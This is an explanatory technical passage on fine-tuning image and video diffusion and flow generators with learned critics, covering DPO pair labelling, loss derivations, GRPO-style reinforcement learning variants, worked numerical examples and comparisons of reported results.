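- Compare the result with the ceiling that annotator agreement allows, and with a predictor that knows only the generators' names.
- Repeat the test on pairs from the one generator that the critic will help train.
- Score single images with a right and a wrong prompt, and compare the critic with its own backbone before preference training.
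- For video, change one property at a time, at several strengths, and have people confirm that they can see the change.
- Try prompts for dark, sad or unattractive pictures, and vary the people shown when the prompt doesn't specify them.
- Check whether visible artefacts raise the score, since training will push the generator towards any that do.

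## Using the critic to label pairs for direct preference optimisation

Once a critic has passed its tests, it can replace human annotators in labelling pairs of outputs. The generator then trains on those labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Labelling finishes before training starts, so the critic can be large and slow, and people can check a sample of the labels first.

### From candidates to pairs

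The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The generator makes several outputs for one prompt, each from different random noise.
2. The critic scores all of them.
3. The highest-scoring output becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The rest go unused.
4. If the gap between the two scores is below a chosen cut-off, the researchers drop the pair.
5. After many prompts, the generator trains on the pairs that remain, with a frozen copy of itself as the reference model.

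*Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generates eight videos per caption and collects about 100,000 pairs at a time, which requires about 800,000 videos. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates four per prompt for one of its generators. Liu and colleagues skip this generation step and use VideoReward to relabel pairs they had already collected from 12 other generators. This saves a lot of computing, but the losing videos show other generators' mistakes rather than those of the generator being trained.

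### How many labels will be wrong

If VideoReward labelled pairs as accurately as it does on VideoGen-RewardBench (73.6%), about 2,640 of every 10,000 labels would be wrong. If the errors are random, they mostly weaken the training signal, because correct labels outnumber them almost three to one. Systematic errors do more harm. If a critic regularly scores still videos too high, for example, the generator learns to make still videos, and labelling more pairs with that critic reinforces the bias.

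Taking the best and worst of several candidates should reduce random errors, since those two tend to differ more in quality than a random pair. If quality and the critic's errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated, a critic that is right on 73.6% of random pairs would correctly order its best and worst of four about 88% of the time, and its best and worst of eight about 95%. The 73.6% is probably too high here, because candidates from one generator are more alike than the benchmark's videos. A critic that is right on 60% of random pairs would reach only about 74% with eight candidates.

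A cut-off on the margin works in the same way. If a critic's scores fit the Bradley–Terry model well, a pair with a margin of 0.8 has a 31% chance of a wrong label, and a pair with a margin of 2 has a 12% chance. But a cut-off doesn't remove systematic errors, because a biased critic can score the worse video much higher.

Strict cut-offs also shrink the dataset quickly. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports human scores on a five-point scale for 9,788 pairs of generated videos. The scores differed by at least one point in 89% of pairs and by at least two points in 33%. Only 11% had a gap of at least two points and a winner that averaged four or more. The winner's score matters because the better of two bad videos is still a poor example to learn from.

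In Dual-IPO, Yang and colleagues tested how much label accuracy affects the generator. They compared four critics with human judgements of videos from two small generators. They then used each critic to label pairs for training CogVideoX-2B, an open video generator that scored 80.91 on VBench beforehand.

| Critic that labelled the pairs | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 at that rate | VBench after DPO |
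|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 63.6% | 3,642 | 80.87 |
| VideoReward | 65.2% | 3,479 | 81.27 |
| VisionReward | 68.4% | 3,156 | 81.31 |
| Dual-IPO's critic | 81.3% | 1,867 | 81.54 |

The order is as expected, but the differences are small. Dual-IPO's critic made about 40% fewer errors than VisionReward, yet the generator trained on its labels scored only 0.23 points higher on VBench. DPO seems to tolerate a good deal of label noise, unless VBench is too coarse to detect the improvement. Dual-IPO's critic had an advantage in accuracy because it was trained on 6,000 labelled pairs of CogVideoX-2B's own videos. VideoReward, which had no such training, fell well short of the critic's 73.6% accuracy.

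### Where the loss comes from

DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective in the first section, whose exact solution for a fixed critic is

p(x | c) = p₀(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) is a number that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the generator:

r(x, c) = β log( p(x | c) / p₀(x | c) ) + β log Z(c)

Nobody can compute Z(c) in practice, because it sums over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(c) cancels. With w for the winner and l for the loser,

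P(w preferred to l) = σ( β log( p(w | c) / p₀(w | c) ) − β log( p(l | c) / p₀(l | c) ) )

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the reference model. The loss depends on which sample the critic scored higher but not on the scores themselves. A pair with a small score gap therefore counts as much as one with a large gap, unless the researchers filter or weight the pairs.

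One obstacle is left. A diffusion model gives no direct value for p(x | c). Diffusion-DPO, a 2023 adaptation of the method, uses prediction error instead. It adds noise to an output, asks both the trained model and the reference model to predict that noise, and treats a smaller error as a sign of higher probability. Define

change(x) = trained model's squared error on x − reference model's squared error on x

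The loss, as Liu and colleagues give it, is then

loss = −log σ( −(β/2) × (change(w) − change(l)) )

averaged over pairs, noise levels and random draws of noise.

For example, suppose β = 20. Before training, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training lowers the error on the winner by 0.10 and raises the error on the loser by 0.05, the difference is −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15. Multiplying by −10 gives 1.5, and since σ(1.5) = 0.82, the loss falls to −log 0.82 = 0.20.

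A large β limits the generator's movement because a small change in the errors brings the loss near zero, after which the pair has little further effect. Liu and colleagues use β = 500, at which a difference of only −0.006 gives the same loss of 0.20.

### Flow models and the constant β

A flow model predicts velocity instead of noise, so its errors need converting. In the straight mixture described earlier, adding (1 − t) times the velocity to the noisy picture recovers the noise. For the pixel in that example, 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4. A mistake in the velocity thus produces a mistake (1 − t) times as large in the noise, and the squared error is (1 − t)² times as large. Putting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives the same formula with velocity errors and a β that depends on the noise level:

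β at noise level t = β × (1 − t)²

If β is 20, this schedule gives 16.2 at t = 0.1, 5 at t = 0.5 and 0.2 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.9, the errors from the worked case give a loss of 0.69, almost the same as its starting value.

Liu and colleagues tried this derived schedule and found that it led to reward hacking and visible artefacts. Their method, Flow-DPO, drops the factor and uses the same β at every noise level. They suggest that a constant β might work better because the schedule nearly removes the restraint at high noise, so the generator can overfit the labels there. Unequal weights also probably make the training uneven, since one network handles every noise level. They add that leaving out the weighting derived from theory improved samples in ordinary diffusion training.

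A small β loosens the restraint but also shrinks each update, which suggests that the labels may at first have very little effect on the noisiest steps. Those steps settle the broad layout, and with it much of the content described in the prompt. The experiments don't separate these effects, so the constant β works in practice but has no firm theoretical basis.

### Judging with the critic that labelled the data

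Liu and colleagues compared the two versions by training their own video generator of about one billion parameters on pairs labelled with the average of VideoReward's three scores. They then used VideoReward to compare each trained generator's videos with the original's. The win rates below are for VideoGen-Eval, a public set of prompts.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
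|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.19 |
| Imitating only the winners | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| DPO, derived schedule | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

With the schedule, the critic's scores for how the videos looked went up, but the videos matched their prompts far less often. Averaging the three scores allows this trade-off. When the researchers labelled the pairs by text alignment alone, the schedule's win rate on text rose to 56%, still behind 65% for the constant β. Reward-weighted regression, which the video method LiFT also uses, imitates every sample with a weight that grows with its score. It did about as well as imitating the winners.

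VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Liu and colleagues did this deliberately, using the critic as a stand-in for people so that they could compare how well different methods learn the same preferences. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it is poor evidence that people would like the videos, since a generator that had learned VideoReward's mistakes would also win.

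The researchers therefore ran a human study on the same prompts, in which two people judged each sample and a third settled disagreements. The judges also preferred the generator trained with constant β to the original. The study did not include the schedule, so the evidence against it comes from VideoReward's text scores, the artefacts the researchers saw, and VBench, where the schedule lost 2.3 points. Despite a 91% win rate on visual quality, the generator trained with constant β gained only 0.22 points in total on VBench, and its VBench quality score fell slightly.

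### Repeated rounds

The pairs show the mistakes the generator made when it produced them. After some training it makes different mistakes, so training on the old pairs helps less. In Dual-IPO, Yang and colleagues found that DPO on a fixed set of pairs improved CogVideoX-2B briefly and then made it worse.

Iterative preference optimisation (IPO) addresses this by working in rounds. After each round, the latest generator makes new videos, the critic labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. Dual-IPO, the later version of the method, can also update the critic between rounds:

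1. The critic, a VLM that reasons before it answers, judges new pairs several times each.
2. The most common verdict becomes the label.
3. A confidence filter drops pairs whose winner does not appear better than a typical video.
4. The critic trains on the labels that remain, about 20,000 per round, and then labels pairs for the generator.

CogVideoX-2B's VBench score rose from 80.91 to 81.69, then 82.42, then 82.74 over three rounds. CogVideoX-5B went from 81.61 to 84.63, and Wan-1.3B went from 84.26 to 86.28 after three rounds and 88.32 after five. People also preferred the trained CogVideoX-2B to the original on text match, motion and realism, although they saw no difference in text match 40.5% of the time. Each round took about two weeks on average and used 128 GPUs to train the generator.

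### Whether to keep the critic frozen

A frozen critic can become outdated as the generator improves, so Yang and colleagues compared frozen and updated critics between the third and fourth rounds. CogVideoX-2B's score fell from 82.74 to 82.33 with the frozen critic and rose to 82.91 with the updated one.

This is a single comparison on one generator, and the difference is 0.58 points. The researchers also monitor VBench during training and update the critic when the score drops, so VBench is not an independent test of the method.

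The updates also use the critic's own answers instead of new human labels. Taking the most common of several answers removes random errors, but if the critic consistently misjudges a certain kind of video, the most common answer will be wrong and training will reinforce the error. A frozen critic's errors at least stay constant, so researchers can measure them once.

Freezing the critic is also less risky in DPO than in methods that use the critic at every training step. Within a round, the generator trains on a fixed set of labels, so it can exploit only the critic's mistakes that appear in those labels. It may be best to keep the critic frozen within each round and have people judge a few hundred new pairs before the next. There is little reason to change the critic unless its accuracy on those pairs has dropped, in which case retraining it on new human labels is safer than retraining it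 on its own labels.

### When the preferred videos barely move

When a critic combines scores for motion and visual quality into one verdict, its label errors typically favour the stiller video. In McSc, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between how much a video moves and how well it scores on visual quality, which is plausible because movement gives a generator more chances to blur a face or lose a limb. More human labels would help, but Li and colleagues, in their survey of video post-training, describe reliable labels for motion as scarce and expensive.

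McSc's correction leaves the verdicts alone and changes how much each side of a pair counts. Its critic scores the movement of objects and of the camera in both videos. Let m be the winner's total movement score minus the loser's. The weights are

winner's weight = 0.5 + σ(m)

loser's weight = 2 − winner's weight

The weights multiply change(w) and change(l) in the DPO loss. If both videos move equally, m is 0, both weights are 1, and the loss is ordinary DPO. If the winner moves less, for example with m = −2, its weight falls to 0.62, so training pulls the generator less strongly towards that video. If the winner moves more, for example with m = 2, its weight rises to 1.38.

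When the formula lowers the winner's weight to 0.62, it raises the loser's to 1.38. Training then pushes the generator away from the loser, which is the livelier video, harder than ordinary DPO would. Lowering both weights for such pairs would seem to fit the aim better.

The reported results are good all the same. The researchers trained VideoCrafter2, an older open generator, and measured VBench's "dynamic degree", which is higher when videos contain more movement:

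| Training | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 80.44 |
| Imitating only the winners | 40.06 | 78.47 |
| VideoDPO, an earlier method | 32.64 | 81.93 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 83.15 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 82.81 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 83.97 |

VideoDPO raised the total score while removing almost a quarter of the movement, a loss that the total alone doesn't show. Comparing it with McSc doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because VideoDPO's labels appear to come from a different critic. The better evidence is within McSc, where using both kinds of motion preserved more movement than using either one. People also preferred McSc's videos to VideoDPO's on motion and overall in a test with 100 groups of videos.

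Training on a critic's labels does not always reduce movement. Over three rounds of IPO, CogVideoX-2B's dynamic degree rose from 59.9 to 69.5. This run used a related loss for single videos labelled good or bad, and its critic had learned from separate human judgements of motion. The run also trained the generator on real videos, which may have helped. Another option is to match the motion within each pair, as DenseDPO does with human labels. With any method, teams should compare the movement in winners and losers before training, because finding a bias then takes far less time than finding it afterwards.

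### Instability and memory

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. In the worked case, the error fell by 0.10 on the winner and rose by 0.05 on the loser. If it had risen by 0.30 on the winner and by 0.45 on the loser, the difference would still be −0.15 and the loss still 0.20, even though the generator would have become worse at both videos.

When Du and colleagues used DPO to train Wan2.1-I2V-14B, an open generator that animates a starting image, the loss soon dropped sharply while the errors on both winners and losers climbed. The videos later broke up into grid-like blur. Du and colleagues argue that an unconstrained network tends to drift this way because a video has so many dimensions that far more possible changes increase the error than reduce it.

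Their method, Reg-DPO, adds the winner's ordinary training error to the loss:

loss = DPO loss + r × trained model's squared error on the winner

The generator can no longer easily lower its loss by getting worse at both videos. In the example above, the loss for the second outcome is now 0.40 × r higher than for the first. Du and colleagues tried fixed values of r and found that training was unstable at small values, such as 25, and smooth at 125 and above. By default, they set r equal to the weight that the DPO loss currently puts on the pair, so training pulls towards the winner twice as strongly as it pushes away from the loser.

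People compared Reg-DPO with plain DPO on three test sets, two for animating images and one for making videos from text. Excluding ties, they preferred the quality of Reg-DPO's videos 67%, 63% and 58% of the time.

In these experiments, the winner of each pair was a real video and the loser was a generated video based on the same prompt, or on the same prompt and opening frame, so the labels did not come from a critic. These labels take little effort to make, and they worked well. With plain DPO, people preferred the generator trained on these pairs in 217 comparisons, preferred one trained on human-labelled pairs of generated videos in 95, and judged 183 to be ties. The extra term should be less useful with critic-labelled pairs, because the winner is then only the generator's own best attempt and includes its mistakes.

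Dual-IPO offers some evidence for that case. Its loss also includes imitation terms, one for preferred samples and one for real videos. CogVideoX-2B scored 80.91 before training. After the first round, it scored 81.17 without the real videos and 81.69 with them. Training on real videos alone lowered the score to 80.63. About two-thirds of the first round's gain therefore depended on adding real videos to the critic's pairs.

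DPO also needs a lot of memory, because it keeps a second copy of the generator as the reference model. For a 14-billion-parameter generator, the weights, the gradients, the optimiser's two running averages and the reference model add up to about 70 billion numbers. Du and colleagues estimate that these take around 130 GB, not counting the videos, which is more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. Every training step also processes two videos instead of one.

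They spread the model and the video frames across several GPUs and process the winner and loser in parallel, which roughly halves peak memory. They also encode the prompts in advance and move frozen parts of the model to ordinary memory when idle, which saves about 10 GB but adds about a minute per batch. Together, these steps more than triple the capacity achieved by splitting the model alone, allowing training on pairs of 200-frame videos at 720 × 1280 pixels with eight GPUs.

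LoRA also saves memory, since only its small added matrices need gradients and optimiser values. Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both chose it mainly for stability, after finding that training every weight could make the generator collapse. LoRA doesn't remove the danger entirely. Liu and colleagues trained for a single pass over their pairs, and report that training Flow-DPO for too long badly damaged the videos even as scores on particular dimensions improved.

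## Using the critic as the reward in reinforcement learning

DPO uses the critic only before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to score new outputs throughout training, so the generator gets feedback on its current mistakes. But a diffusion model doesn't directly give a value for p(x | c), so training can't simply raise the probability of outputs that scored well.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

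Two groups found the same way around this problem at about the same time. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, presented denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, presented a close relative. Both treat generation as a series of decisions:

- The situation at each step is the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy picture.
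- The decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the critic scores the finished picture.

Many diffusion samplers add a little random noise at each step. The next picture therefore comes from a bell curve whose centre the network sets, and a simple formula gives the probability of any particular step. The probability of a finished picture would require adding up every route from noise to that picture, but DDPO needs only the route the sampler took. It changes the weights in the direction

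reward × sum over steps of the gradient of log p(next picture | current picture, prompt)

averaged over many samples. Steps that led to high-scoring pictures become more likely. The method needs only the critic's score and not its inner workings, so even the size of the image file can serve as a reward.

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 against several rewards, including an aesthetic-quality predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. Each round used 256 new images. With the same number of images scored, their method, DDPO, reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression. Training on 45 animals also raised the aesthetic score for other animals and, to a lesser degree, for household objects. During training, the images changed from naturalistic pictures to drawings, although nobody had requested that style. The predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artworks.

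DPOK adds a KL penalty to keep the fine-tuned generator close to the original. The divergence between the two generators' finished images is intractable, so Fan and colleagues penalize the sum of the divergences at each denoising step, which is an upper bound on it. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the critic, mostly on one prompt at a time. Eight people compared the results with those of a generator fine-tuned on its own earlier images, weighted by the same critic's scores, and preferred DPOK's for both image quality and match to the prompt.

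For the prompt "Four roses", which is also a brand of whiskey, the original generator tended to draw whiskey, and its images had an average ImageReward score of −0.52. After training, it drew flowers and scored 1.12.

Black and colleagues also ran DDPO on DPOK's four main test prompts without a KL penalty. It scored higher than DPOK, but for "four wolves in the park" the separate aesthetic score started to fall within 25,000 critic calls.

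### Adding noise to a flow model

Flow models, which most newer generators use, normally have a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise determines every later step. There is no bell curve to give a step's probability, and finding probabilities for a deterministic flow by other means takes a lot of computation. The generator also can't try different next steps from the same noisy picture.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to the sampler. (The two lead researchers also worked on VideoReward.) The new sampler compensates for the added noise, so that in theory the pictures at each noise level have the same distribution as before. Let x be the current picture, t the noise level and s the size of the step. As in the previous section, adding (1 − t) times the velocity to x gives the network's estimate of the noise. Then

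centre = x − s × velocity − s × (σ² / 2t) × estimated noise

next picture = centre + σ × √s × fresh noise

The last term in the first line removes more noise than an ordinary step would, and the second line adds fresh noise back. The formula σ = a × √(t / (1 − t)) sets the amount, and the researcher chooses the number a. Papers call this converting an ordinary differential equation (ODE) into a stochastic one (SDE).

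The pixel from the first section has a value of 0.2 at t = 0.5, a velocity of −1.2 and a noise estimate of −0.4. An ordinary step of size 0.1 always moves it to 0.32. With a = 0.7, the new sampler instead draws the next value from a bell curve centred on 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so every possible value has a probability that training can raise or lower.

Liu and colleagues found that learning was slow at a = 0.1 and that raising a above 0.7 didn't help. With far too much noise, the images became so poor that they earned no reward and training failed.

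### From scores to an update

For each prompt, Flow-GRPO works as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of 24 images with the noisy sampler, and the program records every step.
2. The critic scores the finished images.
3. Each score becomes an advantage, its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. Every step of an image gets that image's advantage.
4. For each step, the program computes a ratio, the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the image.
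5. Training raises the ratio for steps with a positive advantage and lowers it for steps with a negative one, within limits.

Suppose a group of four images has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely. GRPO uses the group's mean as its baseline, so it doesn't need a value network.

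Suppose the sampler drew 0.45 for the pixel above, and an update moves the centre from 0.34 to 0.35. The drawn value is now slightly more likely, so the ratio is 1.02. The update is an improvement if the advantage is 1.34, but it moves the centre the wrong way if the advantage is −1.34.

The limits in the last step come from clipping. For each denoising step, the training objective is

the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

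where the clipped ratio has to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a ratio has passed the limit in the direction that training wants, pushing it further gains nothing. This matters because the images came from slightly older weights, and they are a poor guide to weights that have moved far away. The range can be very narrow. DDPO uses ε = 0.0001.

The KL penalty is easy to compute here. At each step, the trained generator and the reference model produce Gaussian distributions with the same variance, so the divergence depends only on the squared difference between their velocities. Computing it requires an extra pass through the reference model.

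Generating the images takes much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, while 5 steps gave no consistent further gain. Ten-step images have shifted colours and blurred details, but the critic can still rank them because every image in the group has the same flaws.

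Training with PickScore as the critic raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average score from 21.72 to 23.31. If these are raw scores, a gap of that size means the critic would give an image from the trained generator about an 83% chance of being preferred to one from the original. The run without a KL penalty reached 23.41, but it produced nearly identical images from different starting noise. The automatic quality measures did not detect this loss of diversity because they score one image at a time.

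The penalty had a clearer effect on quality when the reward came from rules instead of a learned critic. Flow-GRPO raised the same generator's accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. A separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it. Training with the penalty took longer.

### Extending the method to video

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, applied a similar method to both images and video. Their video generators were HunyuanVideo, which works from text, and SkyReels-I2V, which animates a starting image. Two of their changes matter most:

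- All outputs for one prompt start from the same noise. With different starting noise, video training became unstable and led to reward hacking.
- They leave out the KL penalty by default, because it made little difference in their experiments.

When choosing a video critic, Xue and colleagues found VideoScore's rewards too unstable for training and VisionReward inaccurate on individual dimensions. They used VideoReward, which they call VideoAlign, but dropped its text-alignment score because that was unstable too. They also gave the critic more frames per second than it takes by default.

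For HunyuanVideo, VideoReward's visual-quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. These are nearly equal gains of 2.52 and 2.48 points. The paper reports them as 56% and 181%, but the percentages mean little because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. VideoReward also supplied the training reward, so independent evidence has to come from people. Xue and colleagues asked human artists to judge outputs for 240 image prompts and for 200 prompts for each of the two video generators, and the artists preferred the trained generators' outputs.

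### One score for every step

Giving every step the same advantage is crude. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu, He and Li point out that this gives the early steps, which settle the layout, the same weight as the late ones, which add detail. If an image has a good layout but a badly drawn hand, you can't tell from a single score which steps to change.

Xue and colleagues found that training on only the first 30% of the steps gave much, but not all, of the benefit of training on every step. They now train on a random 60% of the steps, which saves time.

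*MixGRPO* (2025) adds noise only within a window of sampling steps and updates the generator only on those steps. Sampling is deterministic outside the window, so any differences between samples that arise during sampling must come from the window. As training proceeds, the window moves from the noisy steps towards the clean ones.

Other methods in the survey try to measure each step's contribution. TreeGRPO starts several continuations from one half-finished image and compares their final scores, which isolates the effect of the later steps. It trains 2.4 times as fast. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image at each step and credits the step with the change in the critic's score. This gives a more detailed signal but needs about ten critic calls per image instead of one when there are ten steps. The critic also has to score blurry predictions from the early steps, and few critics were trained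 on such images.

### When the scores barely differ

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. If four images score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, the mean is 0.715 and the standard deviation is 0.0112. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A difference that may be only noise in the critic therefore changes the generator as strongly as a large difference in quality.

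Critics often give similar images almost equal scores, so any small bias in the critic becomes a strong training signal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and argue that it is a root cause of reward hacking. In their runs, training with HPSv2 led to oversaturated images and training with UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark ones, even as the scores kept rising.

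Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A critic compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the comparisons put four images in a consistent order, the rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that this helps partly because win rates are more spread out than scores. But Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. The win rates 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.373, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

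A more convincing argument for win rates is that critics, like annotators, may rank two similar images more reliably than they score them. Win rates also limit the influence of a single extreme score. Neither benefit helps when the images are equally good, because a critic that has to choose a winner will still rank them, and GRPO will weight that ranking as heavily as one based on real differences. Skipping groups with very small score differences, or subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, would address that case more directly.

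Wang and colleagues report an overall gain of 5.84% on UniGenBench, a 600-prompt test that they built and that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The gains were largest for drawing text (12.69%) and for prompts that require logical reasoning (12.04%). However, comparing every pair in a group of 24 images takes 276 comparisons, whereas an ordinary critic needs only 24 scores.

### Training on noised images instead of sampling steps

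*DiffusionNFT* (2025) doesn't use step probabilities. The generator makes images with any sampler, and the critic scores them. Training then adds noise to these images and teaches the network to predict the velocity, much as in pre-training. Adding noise is called the forward process because it runs from image to noise. The method doesn't need to record the sampling steps or make the sampler random.

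If the network only imitated the good images, the bad ones would go to waste. DiffusionNFT uses both by forming two predictions from the old network, which made the images, and the current one:

positive prediction = (1 − β) × old velocity + β × current velocity

negative prediction = (1 + β) × old velocity − β × current velocity

Here β is a number the researcher chooses, and it has a different role from the β in the KL penalty. The positive prediction moves with the current network, while the negative one moves the opposite way. As Ban and colleagues write it, the loss for an image with weight w is

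loss = w × (positive prediction − target)² + (1 − w) × (negative prediction − target)²

where the target is the true velocity. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for better images.

Suppose the target is −1.2, the old network predicted −1.0 and β = 1. For this one example, the loss is smallest when

current velocity = −1.0 + (2w − 1) × (−0.2)

With w = 1, the network should learn −1.2, which is plain imitation. With w = 0, it should learn −0.8, which moves away from the image by the same amount. With w = 0.5, it should stay at −1.0. In practice, the network must fit many images and noise levels at once, so it learns a compromise.

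An advantage can be negative or greater than 1, so it needs converting before it can serve as w. One simple way is to clip it to [−2, 2], divide by 4 and add 0.5. Advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 then become weights of 0.16, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.84. An average image gets a weight of 0.5 and has no effect.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which adapts the method to another type of generator, describes the weights as splitting the old generator's outputs into a positive and a negative distribution. An image with a weight of 0.84 counts mostly towards the positive distribution and a little towards the negative one. The difference between the two distributions gives the direction in which to move the generator.

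*DiffusionNFT* reports 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO in the most favourable case. The method reduces computation in several ways, including by removing the noisy sampler and the training pass for every recorded step.

### Gains, and who measured them

Results from these methods are hard to compare, because the generators, the critics and the judges all differ.

| Run | Generator | Reward | Result | Judge |
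|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK, Fan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 183 prompts | ImageReward | ImageReward 0.13 → 0.58 | The same critic |
| Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | ImageReward 0.87 → 1.28 | A different critic |
| DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | GenEval 65.9% → 56.1% | Object detector |
| DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | GenEval 65.9% → 68.7% | Object detector |
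| DiffusionNFT, Ban and colleagues | FLUX.2-dev | Preference critic and rubrics | Arena score 1,133 → 1,202 | Visitors to Arena |

The two FLUX.1-dev runs show how much the results depend on the reward. Training with HPSv2.1 alone raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372, but the generator got worse at following prompts and its pictures took on an oily look. Adding CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, reversed the decline in prompt following but gave up some of the HPSv2.1 gain. Xue and colleagues compute an advantage for each critic separately and add the advantages, so that a critic with a wider range of scores doesn't dominate.

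The FLUX.2-dev result is the strongest evidence in the table that people like the outcome of this training, since it comes from Arena's blind votes. The 69-point gap means the trained model wins about 60% of votes against the original. The result doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because the rubrics also rewarded the generator for following the prompt.

### Cost and stability compared with DPO

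With DanceGRPO's default settings, each round uses 32 prompts with 12 outputs each, so the generator makes 384 outputs and each critic scores all of them. At 25 steps per output, generation takes 9,600 passes through the network. Training on 60% of the steps takes another 5,760 passes, each with a gradient. The round produces four weight updates, so each critic scores 96 outputs per update. Text-to-video training used 64 H800 GPUs, and training FLUX used 32.

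DPO makes no critic calls during training, but it can still need more outputs in total. Dual-IPO generated about 800,000 videos for one set of pairs, while 300 of these reinforcement learning rounds would use about 115,000 outputs. However, a team can reuse DPO's labelled pairs, for example to try ten values of β, while each new reinforcement learning run has to generate and score its own outputs.

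Fresh samples seem to help. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with DPO and other methods, using the same rewards and the same number of images per prompt. Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward. An online version of DPO, which switched to a newer copy of the generator every 40 steps to make its pairs, came second, ahead of DPO with pairs from the original generator. Part of Flow-GRPO's advantage over ordinary DPO therefore comes from up-to-date samples, which DPO can also use.

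Xue and colleagues found a much larger gap. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, while online DPO reached only 0.241. Online DPO did well in the Flow-GRPO experiments, so this small gain suggests that the DPO settings were poor. Both comparisons also measure success by the reward used in training.

DPO sometimes outperforms GRPO. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared them on a generator that produces images piece by piece, as a language model produces text, using the same critics and the same number of images per prompt. DPO did 11.53% better on average on the benchmark that matched the training prompts, while GRPO did better on a different one. The result may not carry over to diffusion models, but it fits the idea that training on fixed pairs generalizes less well.

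Neither approach is stable by default. DPO can make the generator worse at producing both the preferred and the rejected output. In reinforcement learning, small choices about sampling can make training fail. Xue and colleagues report that DDPO's original objective always diverged on flow models. In DanceGRPO, a high noise setting sometimes left visible noise in the finished images. Some generators need classifier-free guidance, which combines predictions made with and without the prompt. For these, training had to cover both predictions, which doubled memory use. One of them, SkyReels-I2V, was much more stable with one update per round instead of four.

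### What released generators use

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that generators in commercial use relied mostly on DPO or on the critic's gradient, because earlier reinforcement learning methods had been unstable at scale. Three months later, the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) described a released image generator trained with both DPO and GRPO.

In post-training, Qwen-Image first learns to imitate carefully chosen images that are clear, detailed, bright and realistic. DPO follows on a relatively large scale because it takes less compute than GRPO and uses preference data prepared in advance. A smaller round of GRPO then makes fine adjustments, with a reward model scoring new samples during training.

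This division of labour makes sense because DPO takes less compute than GRPO. DPO can correct the common faults across many prompts, and GRPO then works on the faults that remain in the generator's current outputs. This order also limits the time the generator has to exploit the critic's mistakes. However, the report justifies the order by scale and efficiency, and its description of the two stages includes no test against DPO or GRPO alone.

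## Using the critic's gradient, and choosing among samples

In reinforcement learning, the critic supplies a single score per output. A differentiable critic can also supply its gradient, which measures how steeply the score rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. Training can pass this gradient back through the image to the generator's weights.

The pixel from the earlier examples has a value of 0.2 at t = 0.5 and a velocity of −1.2, so subtracting t times the velocity predicts a finished value of 0.8. Suppose the critic's score rises by 2 per unit of brightness at this pixel. Lowering the velocity by 0.01 would then raise the pixel by 0.005 and the score by 0.01. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, finds the changes to the generator's weights that lower the velocity. The gradient passes through the critic, but the critic's weights stay frozen.

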